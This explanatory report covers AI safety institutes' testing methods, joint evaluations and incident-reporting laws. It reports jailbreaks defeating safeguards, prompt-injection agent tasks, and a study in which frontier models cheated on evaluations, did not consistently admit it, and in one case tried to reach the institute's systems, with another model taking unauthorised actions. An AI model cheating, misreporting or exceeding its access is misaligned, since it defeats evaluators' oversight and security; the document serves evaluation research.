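The UK institute planned three tiers of testing so that it would spend the most time on the most worrying models. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If it shows a marked increase in a dangerous ability, staff spend another one to two weeks improving their prompts, devising new attacks and reading individual successes and failures. A large jump in ability then calls for full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. Putting a model through all three tiers would therefore take more than a month.

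If the first tier's automated questions miss a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the more careful work. UK AISI called this an open scientific question and described its tiers as an ideal it had not yet reached.

Many of the automated questions are open-ended. Another AI model marks the answers against a guide written by specialists, and staff check its marks against those of human experts. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark but show less of what a model can do.

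In longer tasks, the model works as an agent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the procedure in their technical report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing software sends the model a description of its task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model proposes an action, such as running a program, and the software carries it out on an isolated virtual computer. The result goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps. Many cyber tasks require the agent to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, because software can check the answer automatically.

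An agent can fail because its tools do not work properly, which makes the model look safer than it is. The two institutes therefore practised on a separate set of tasks, fixed the problems, and then ran the real tests. When UK testers later spent two weeks refining a cyber agent's tools and instructions, its success rate on practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the underlying model was the same. The refined agent also needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate.

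Results also depend on the number of attempts. For tasks where a user could easily see whether the agent had succeeded, the institutes counted a success if any of *N* attempts worked. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A report that an agent "can solve" a task may therefore describe a task the agent usually fails. For a hacker who can keep trying, 65% may be more relevant than 10%.

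Human experts look for what the automated tasks miss. UK testers sometimes ask a model for help with specific steps in a scenario such as a particular crime. They may also start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model can get. They usually try each scenario only once.

The testers then report privately to the developer. In the best case, the developer changes the safeguards and the testers test them again. OpenAI and the UK institute went through several such rounds in 2025. Publication comes later and usually covers only part of the work.

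### What the institutes found in 2024

In its first published exercise, in April 2024, the UK institute tested publicly available models on cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards. The models could supply knowledge that could be used for harm in some areas but struggled in others. Even basic jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around safeguards) worked.

The US and UK institutes published their first joint test before release in November 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared it with the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each institute ran its own tasks. The main scores appear in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

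| Institute | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK | Apprentice-level tasks within a set of 47 cyber challenges | 36% | 29% |
| US | Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human improvement | 57% | 48% |
| UK | Private software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% |
| UK | Private general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% |

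These differences are easy to overinterpret. On 40 tasks, scores of 32.5% and 35% differ by one success, 13 versus 14. If each task is either solved or unsolved, the standard error, a measure of how much the score might vary with a different choice of tasks, is about 7 percentage points. To reduce the risk of missing a new danger, the institutes had also adapted their agents mainly to the two Sonnet models, which could explain a small lead over OpenAI's.

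The upgraded Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the US institute's multiple-choice biology questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. The UK institute also tested the model on biology but did not publish its findings.

Public jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the US tests, and UK testers routinely defeated them with public and private methods. The institutes published these results four weeks after the model went on sale, although Anthropic had received their findings before release. They explicitly declined to judge whether the model was fit for release. In December, they repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, as reported in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

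### Two years of tests in one report

The Frontier AI Trends Report brought together UK tests of more than 30 systems released between 2022 and October 2025. Testers ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results, unless otherwise noted.

Models' abilities had risen quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, the best models' average success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025, for the first time, a model completed a cyber task that would normally need a human with more than ten years' experience. The UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months.

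The institute also studied people to find out whether such scores matter outside a test. Non-experts wrote procedures for a virology experiment, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible procedure (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), which is a smaller effect than being 4.7 times as likely to produce one. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would correspond to a success rate of about 54%, which would still be a large effect. Writing a feasible procedure is only one step, and a person would have to carry it out in a laboratory.

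The institute found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system whose safeguards it tested. But some systems had become much harder to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known way past one model's protections against biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, the expert had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas. Safeguards on other models released at about the same time, and against other types of request, remained easy to get past.

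More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. Developers can therefore improve their safeguards considerably if they choose, so it is useful to show them exactly where those safeguards fail.

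The institute also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Models could sandbag when told to. A search of more than 2,700 records of past tests found no model that stated an intention to underperform unprompted. A few models did notice that they were being tested and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that hid its intention.

The US center has published less about its work. It has released an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and NIST reported in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. That total does not show which safeguards failed or whether the developers fixed them. It also cannot be compared with the UK total, because NIST counts evaluations and the UK institute counts systems, and one system may go through several evaluations.

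### Models that cheat on tests

By July 2026 testers had a new reason to doubt high scores. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked sometimes tried to cheat. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. For instance, a model could cheat on a cyber task by searching the internet for the answer, or by attacking the software that ran the test instead of its assigned target.

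The institute had not told any of the models to cheat. Another AI model checked the record of each run for violations. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used violations they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because it still misses some, the reported rates are minimum estimates.

The institute showed its rates only in a chart, but Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gave the figures. Each model made 475 runs:

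| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The lowest rate represents about 37 runs and the highest about 67. If the runs were independent, chance could shift each rate by two or three percentage points in either direction. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but the figures are not precise enough to rank OpenAI's three models. The runs probably included repeated attempts at the same tasks, which would make the real uncertainty greater. The institute saw no clear connection between ability and cheating, and suspected that the details of each model's training mattered more.

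When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the reasoning that models write while they work was not enough either, because it often contained nothing about the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead anyway.

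In one UK AISI test, a mistake by the institute had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Institutes therefore need security against the models they test as well as against outside hackers.

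A tester who sees only the final score cannot detect cheating, which inflates it, or sandbagging, which lowers it. The UK institute's staff now read records by hand before they publish capability results. As far as they know, no undetected cheating has affected those results, though they can't rule it out. This takes time, which is scarce before a release. Cheating had already seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

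### How much the developers control

A developer that can refuse a test can also set conditions for it. It could allow testers one week instead of four, withhold the helpful-only version or insist that the results stay private. An institute may accept poor conditions because it would otherwise get no access, and it may hesitate to criticise a company whose next model it hopes to test. This is the main objection to voluntary testing, and the institutes' own publications contain much evidence for it.

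Testing time has clearly been short. In their 2024 report on Sonnet, the two institutes expected ordinary users to find ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards that the institutes had not had time to find. A developer can limit a test without intending to, by setting a release date for commercial reasons and handing over the model late. The UK institute has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model, but it would then have to show that the two models are similar enough.

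Limits on access also affected the cheating study. The UK institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it examined how only three of the five models reason about cheating. One of the two it left out had the highest cheating rate.

The institute's choices about what to publish are harder to judge. The Trends Report does not name the model that took 10 minutes to break or the one that took seven hours, although customers and regulators would want to know. The institute's staff explain that they wanted to show general trends rather than compare companies, and that they withheld some methods to prevent misuse. Both reasons are reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell how much the institute left out for these reasons and how much because a developer might object. Anonymous results also do little to embarrass developers with weak safeguards, and embarrassment might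 be one of the institute's few means of putting pressure on them.

The institutes and developers reply that cooperation has brought deeper access than a hostile examiner could expect, and has led to fixes. The best evidence comes from two accounts that developers published on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's protections against biological misuse, starting in May of that year. OpenAI gave the testers unfinished safeguards, helpful-only models and the internal reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that would normally ban an attacker's account. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced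 more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to defeat the whole system, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

Anthropic gives a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers, the filters that look for jailbreaks, and showed the testers how the classifiers scored each attempt. It also gave them descriptions of the safeguards and their known weaknesses. After the testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that jailbreak. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in contact daily.

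The companies chose what to include in both accounts, and neither lists every problem the institutes found. But UK AISI welcomed their publication, and NIST referred to "concrete security improvements" from the US center's work. The companies also admitted some embarrassing failures, which makes the accounts more believable than a general statement that government testing went well.

These tests are weaker evidence that problems get fixed before release. The US center found two serious vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another type of attack, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but the center had found it in the released product. The center's early access had been only for learning how the system worked.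 Anthropic likewise reported that testers had found weaknesses both before and after deployment. The UK institute's repeated tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards are a better example of repairs before release, since they began about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out.

Deep access also has drawbacks. Testers who know how a filter works find weaknesses faster than a criminal would, so the time they take is a poor guide to how long an attacker would need. An institute that has spent several months helping a developer design its safeguards is also partly judging its own advice when it tests them, so someone else should probably carry out the final test.

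Cooperation gave the institutes much better access than one would expect from the objection, at least with two developers in 2025. Outsiders gained less access, because they still depend on what the developer and the institute decide to publish. Cooperation also did not oblige either developer to offer the same access for its next model.

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the UK institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Ticong (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that people familiar with the matter had told the Financial Times the decision caused concern in the government and at the institute. The Cabinet Office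 replied that the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic.

The reason remained unclear. A few weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed that an older Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during one of its cyber tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened security. Anthropic may therefore have been acting out of caution, but it may also have had other reasons. The institute had no legal power to demand an explanation.

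The institute could not test Mythos 5.1 as a customer, because only selected American organisations could use it. Claude Fable 5.1, which was generally available, had the same underlying model but blocked some of the sensitive work that Mythos allowed. Testers could examine those blocks after release, when attackers could already exploit any weakness the testers found. Later that month, reports emerged that the institute would not get to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that had supplied the best evidence a year earlier that voluntary access works. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

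## Joint tests between institutes, from 2024

An institute that a developer leaves out of a test could still learn about the model from a counterpart abroad, if the counterpart were free to share its results and both institutes knew that their scores were comparable. Since 2024 the institutes have signed several cooperation agreements and run three joint testing exercises, which showed that two competent testers can easily disagree.

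### The network and its smaller agreements

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The membership was the same in July 2026 and did not include India or China.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits a narrower aim than the founders' "international cooperation on AI safety", as the members now want agreed ways to measure what advanced AI can do. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the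 US center would also "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

Pairs of countries have made their own agreements. In April 2024 the UK and the US agreed to carry out at least one joint test, according to The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models for safety*, and they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together that autumn. The UK and Canada promised staff exchanges and shared computing power before Canada's institute had opened, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. Australia signed a memorandum with Canada in March 2026 and another with the UK on 25 May. The Australian Government (2026) explained that, under the UK memorandum, the two institutes aim to share information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, exchange testing methods and do joint research.

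The institutes have not settled exactly what they may tell one another. The UK institute restricts information about unreleased models to named lists of staff. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that both institutes should pass some categories of information to the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. In February 2026, the network's members still listed what to share as an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

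Canada's institute has since proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry department, ISED. The paper recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for three audiences. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. Trusted bodies, including the network's members, could receive a jailbreak method through a secure channel. The public would get only a general description, because attackers could use the full method. Evaluators would also hold back dangerous test material, such as questions and answers about weapons, and a large share of their ordinary test questions, which developers might otherwise use to train new models. The advice does not bind the network's other members.

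### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to compare their own testing methods. They used public benchmarks that were too easy to tell good models apart but adequate for this comparison. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the results.

All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, giving it eight worked examples and having it reason step by step. The model answered 96.4% of problems correctly in the US institute's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's. The US and UK figures had margins of about half a percentage point, so chance was unlikely to explain Singapore's lower score.

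The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the model's output length and to how their software extracted the final answer. If a model solves a problem correctly but reaches its length limit before stating the answer, the software records a failure. It may also record a failure if the answer key says "42" and the model writes "42 dollars". After the corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%.

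The reading test, SQuAD2.0, produced a wider gap, and this time there was no error to correct. The US institute's score was 82.7%, Singapore's 77.5% and the UK's 73.3%. These are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of the model's answer that belongs in the correct answer, and recall *R*, the share of the correct answer that the model gave:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model replies "It is Paris", recall is 1 but precision is 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. Telling the model to reply with only the answer can therefore raise its score without improving its reading. The US institute wrote detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first. The UK and Singapore institutes gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The US score is probably closer to what a skilled user could get from the model, and the UK score to what someone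 would get by simply asking.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise. The network first reported on it in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Every member except the US took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

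Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The published results do not identify which model received which score. Safeguards in other languages were usually weaker than in English, by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreak protection was the weakest, with acceptable responses falling to about 50% for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

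The institutes also had a third AI model judge every response. Its verdicts differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Those rates are as large as the gaps between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a tester who relied on the judge alone could easily get the comparison wrong. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The judge passed the response because of the warning, but the human annotator failed it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

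Translation can also change what a prompt tests. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, where the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. A prompt meant to get the model to infringe that copyright was therefore a request for something legal.

### Agents, leaks and fraud

The third exercise was the network's largest and the first to test agents. Members presented it in Vancouver in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The US again did not take part.

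Singapore led the first strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It covered nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay from the earlier ten and adding Hindi. In each language, two agents attempted the same 156 tasks with simulated tools, so that no real email or payment could go out. Model A was a large closed model, and Model B was a smaller open-weight one.

In 93 of the tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. Another 38 were harmless tasks in which a file or web page contained a malicious instruction that the agent had to resist. The remaining 25 were harmless requests with a hidden risk, such as a list of tweets to post that included a password. In these, the agent had to finish the job safely or ask for clarification.

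Model A passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The two together passed about 40% in English, slightly more than overall, but English was not consistently the safest language. With 156 tasks, two percentage points is about three tasks. The agents did worse than the chatbots in the second exercise, but the models and tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence that agents are less safe.

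These pass rates also mix safety with competence. Agents failed about 30% of the harmless English tasks because they could not carry them out. Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. When the user was harmless, the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute suspected that they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. In at least one case, both agents refused a harmful request in English but carried it out in Telugu, posing as a phone company and sending a customer a fake link for changing a PIN.

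Translating the tools was harder than translating the prompts. The Telugu team wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the task and the tool. Some agents turned the names back into English, so the software found no match and the task failed.

Two other models judged the agents' work and disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

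The choice of scorer could even change which agent looked safer. The Japanese and Australian institutes' chapters in Seah and colleagues give these pass rates for the 25 harmless English tasks with a trap:

| Scorer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Australian institute | 72% | 12% |
| Japanese institute | 68% | 28% |
| One of the judge models | 68% | 72% |

Model B passed 3, 7 or 18 of 25 tasks. The Australian institute attributed most of Model B's failures to incomplete tool use. Under the scoring guide, annotators could mark such a case as a fail if the agent could not use its tools, or as "not applicable" if a technical failure made its safety impossible to judge. Annotators could reasonably disagree about which label applied, and the judge models did not have the "not applicable" label. This may explain part of the difference between the three pass counts, though Seah and colleagues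 do not give a cause.

### Agents in cyber tests

The UK led the second strand, and the EU AI Office and Australia also ran tests. They evaluated two open models, E and F, on the 79 tasks of the InterCode benchmark and the 40 harder tasks of Cybench. In both benchmarks, an agent must find a hidden flag. Each agent normally had ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

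The choice of benchmark affected success rates the most. With the basic prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on InterCode and 11% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in about 57% and 8%. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, for example, the agents usually ran Python through another tool.

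Doubling the token limit on Cybench produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. The transcripts showed that the extra tokens rarely helped because Model E often repeated a plan that had already failed. Model F tended to give up instead.

Repeated attempts at each task reduced the uncertainty in the scores up to about the fifth attempt, but made little difference after that. They also showed how inconsistent the agents were. On 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded would give it a much higher score than averaging the attempts.

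Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's barely changed. The report's closing summary swaps the two models. Model F's other settings limited its choice of words, which may have kept its score stable. Testing two models at the same temperature therefore does not guarantee equal conditions.

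Testers' errors caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task gave the wrong name for a file the agent needed, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues note that more capable models might have found a way around such faults, so the scores may be too low.

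### What comparable results require

Suppose one institute reports 96% for a model and another reports 90%. To find out whether they disagree about the model or only about the test, they need to use the same tasks, in the same version and translation. They also need to record every setting, including the exact model version, prompts, tools, temperature, token limit and number of attempts. They need to record which company hosts the model too, because some hosts run compressed versions that perform worse.

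Even identical settings would not have revealed the misnamed file, so the institutes must keep full transcripts and be able to exchange them. They also need the same scoring rules, including one for technical failures, and people must check a sample of any AI judge's decisions in each language. Each score needs a margin of error. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better.

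The network (NAAIMES) adopted most of these practices in its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July. The guidance requires the same scoring for every model but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. In that case, testers should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, so they do not tailor the prompts to the final test.

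The guidance covers automated tests built from existing benchmarks. It leaves out red-team tests and barely covers agents, which the members plan to take up next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Red-team tests will be harder to standardise because a good red team adapts its attacks to each model, so two teams rarely perform the same task. The transcripts that one institute would need to check another's work also contain working attacks, which are among the most sensitive material an institute holds.

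The joint exercises did not face this problem because they mostly used models that anyone could already obtain and fixed sets of mainly public tasks. The institutes were studying their methods, and in the second and third exercises they hid which model earned which score, so readers cannot use the results to rank models by safety. The exercises also did not test whether an institute with early access to an unreleased model would, or could, share its findings with an institute that lacked it.

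## Rules that require incident reports, 2025 to 2026

Institutes share test results with one another only by agreement. Incident reporting was mostly voluntary too, but since August 2025 a few laws have required developers to report certain incidents to a government. These laws apply to few companies and usually require a report only after serious harm. Only one of them requires reports to go to an AI safety institute.

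### The OECD's common form

The OECD wanted countries to agree on the contents of an incident report before they set up their own systems, because reconciling those systems afterwards would take a lot of work. It had already defined incidents and hazards, and in early 2025 it published a common form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD website on product recalls. They kept the ten questions that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 others they considered essential.

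Seven of the 29 questions are compulsory. They cover the title, a description, the AI system's connection with the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version, the developer's name and the steps needed to reproduce the event are optional. This suits members of the public, who often do not know which model a company's chatbot uses. But testers at an institute could do little with a report that answered only the compulsory questions. Perset and colleagues accept that some governments may want to make more questions compulsory, or to ask companies with privileged access about causes.

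The severity scale on the OECD's reporting form runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so it includes near misses. One of the four co-chairs of the OECD's expert group came from the US AI Safety Institute and another from the European Commission. But the form is only a data format, which does not require anyone to report incidents and gives no guidance on preventing a repeat.

### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

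The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" from two groups of companies, which it calls providers. One group makes high-risk systems, such as AI for medical devices or hiring. The other makes general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

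- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the Act, reports on high-risk systems go to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The reports are due within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm.

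It is hard to establish whether this duty applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which kept its starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, accordingly lists the duty as in force since that day for AI in many regulated products and describes the omnibus as bringing it forward.

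However, the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended Act will also generally cover high-risk systems sold before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems yet, and so has no incidents to report under Article 73. A regulator might reject that argument, but many Article 73 reports are unlikely before December 2027.

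The duty is much clearer for the largest models, whose providers must report serious incidents to the Commission. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) lists their other duties, including model evaluations, adversarial testing and protection against theft. Under *Article 113* of the Act, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the omnibus did not change that date. The Commission's power to fine these providers began a year later.

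The Act requires these providers to report "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Providers may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the earliest deadline, so there may be fewer reports than incidents.

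The five-day category is broader than the Act's list of harms. For example, if someone steals a model's weights, the developer must report the theft even if no one has misused them. But the Code has limited legal force, so a developer that has not signed it can argue about how much delay is undue, though it must still report serious incidents.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Few companies had been reporting incidents voluntarily, and CalMatters (2025) put the number that did so regularly at only three of the 13 in a recent Stanford study.

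The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report a "critical safety incident", which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, defines as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
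- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce it. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, the model escaping the control of its developer or user, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

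These thresholds are very high. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not alone count as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. An attack that caused $900 million in damage but no injuries would probably not count either, unless the model had also deceived its developer. Deception is the only one of the four incident types that does not require physical harm or enormous financial loss, so only that part of the definition covers near misses.

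Developers must report incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The form does not have to include the model's version.

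New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. It also specifies that a fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

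The main difference is that New York requires faster reporting. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Suppose a developer finds strong evidence of an incident on Monday 1 February 2027 and confirms it two weeks later. New York would require a report by Thursday 4 February. In California, the developer might argue that it discovered the incident only on 15 February, which would give it until 2 March.

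Both states let their attorneys general seek penalties of up to $1 million, and New York allows up to $3 million for later violations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million. New York's penalty for failing to report applies only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty. For a developer just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. If disclosure would cost a developer more in lost business than the fine, the fine gives it little financial reason to report.

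Both laws make disclosure less damaging to developers by keeping reports out of public records. This partly solves the collective action problem that Avin and colleagues described, because a developer can inform the government without telling its customers. But competitors won't learn much either, because they will see only anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

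### Who receives what

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: largest general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice perhaps December 2027 or later | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | The system's provider | The model's provider | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
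| Trigger | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Any of four critical safety incidents | The same four |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Receiver | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
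| Near misses | No | Only some cybersecurity breaches | Only some deception of the developer | Only some deception of the developer |
| Events inside the developer | Not before the system is on the market | Open to dispute before release | Yes, if they meet the definition | Yes, if they meet the definition |
| Routine publication | None | None | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
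| May the receiver pass a report on? | Yes; it must notify the Commission | Yes, to relevant national authorities | Yes, to the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Yes, to other government bodies |

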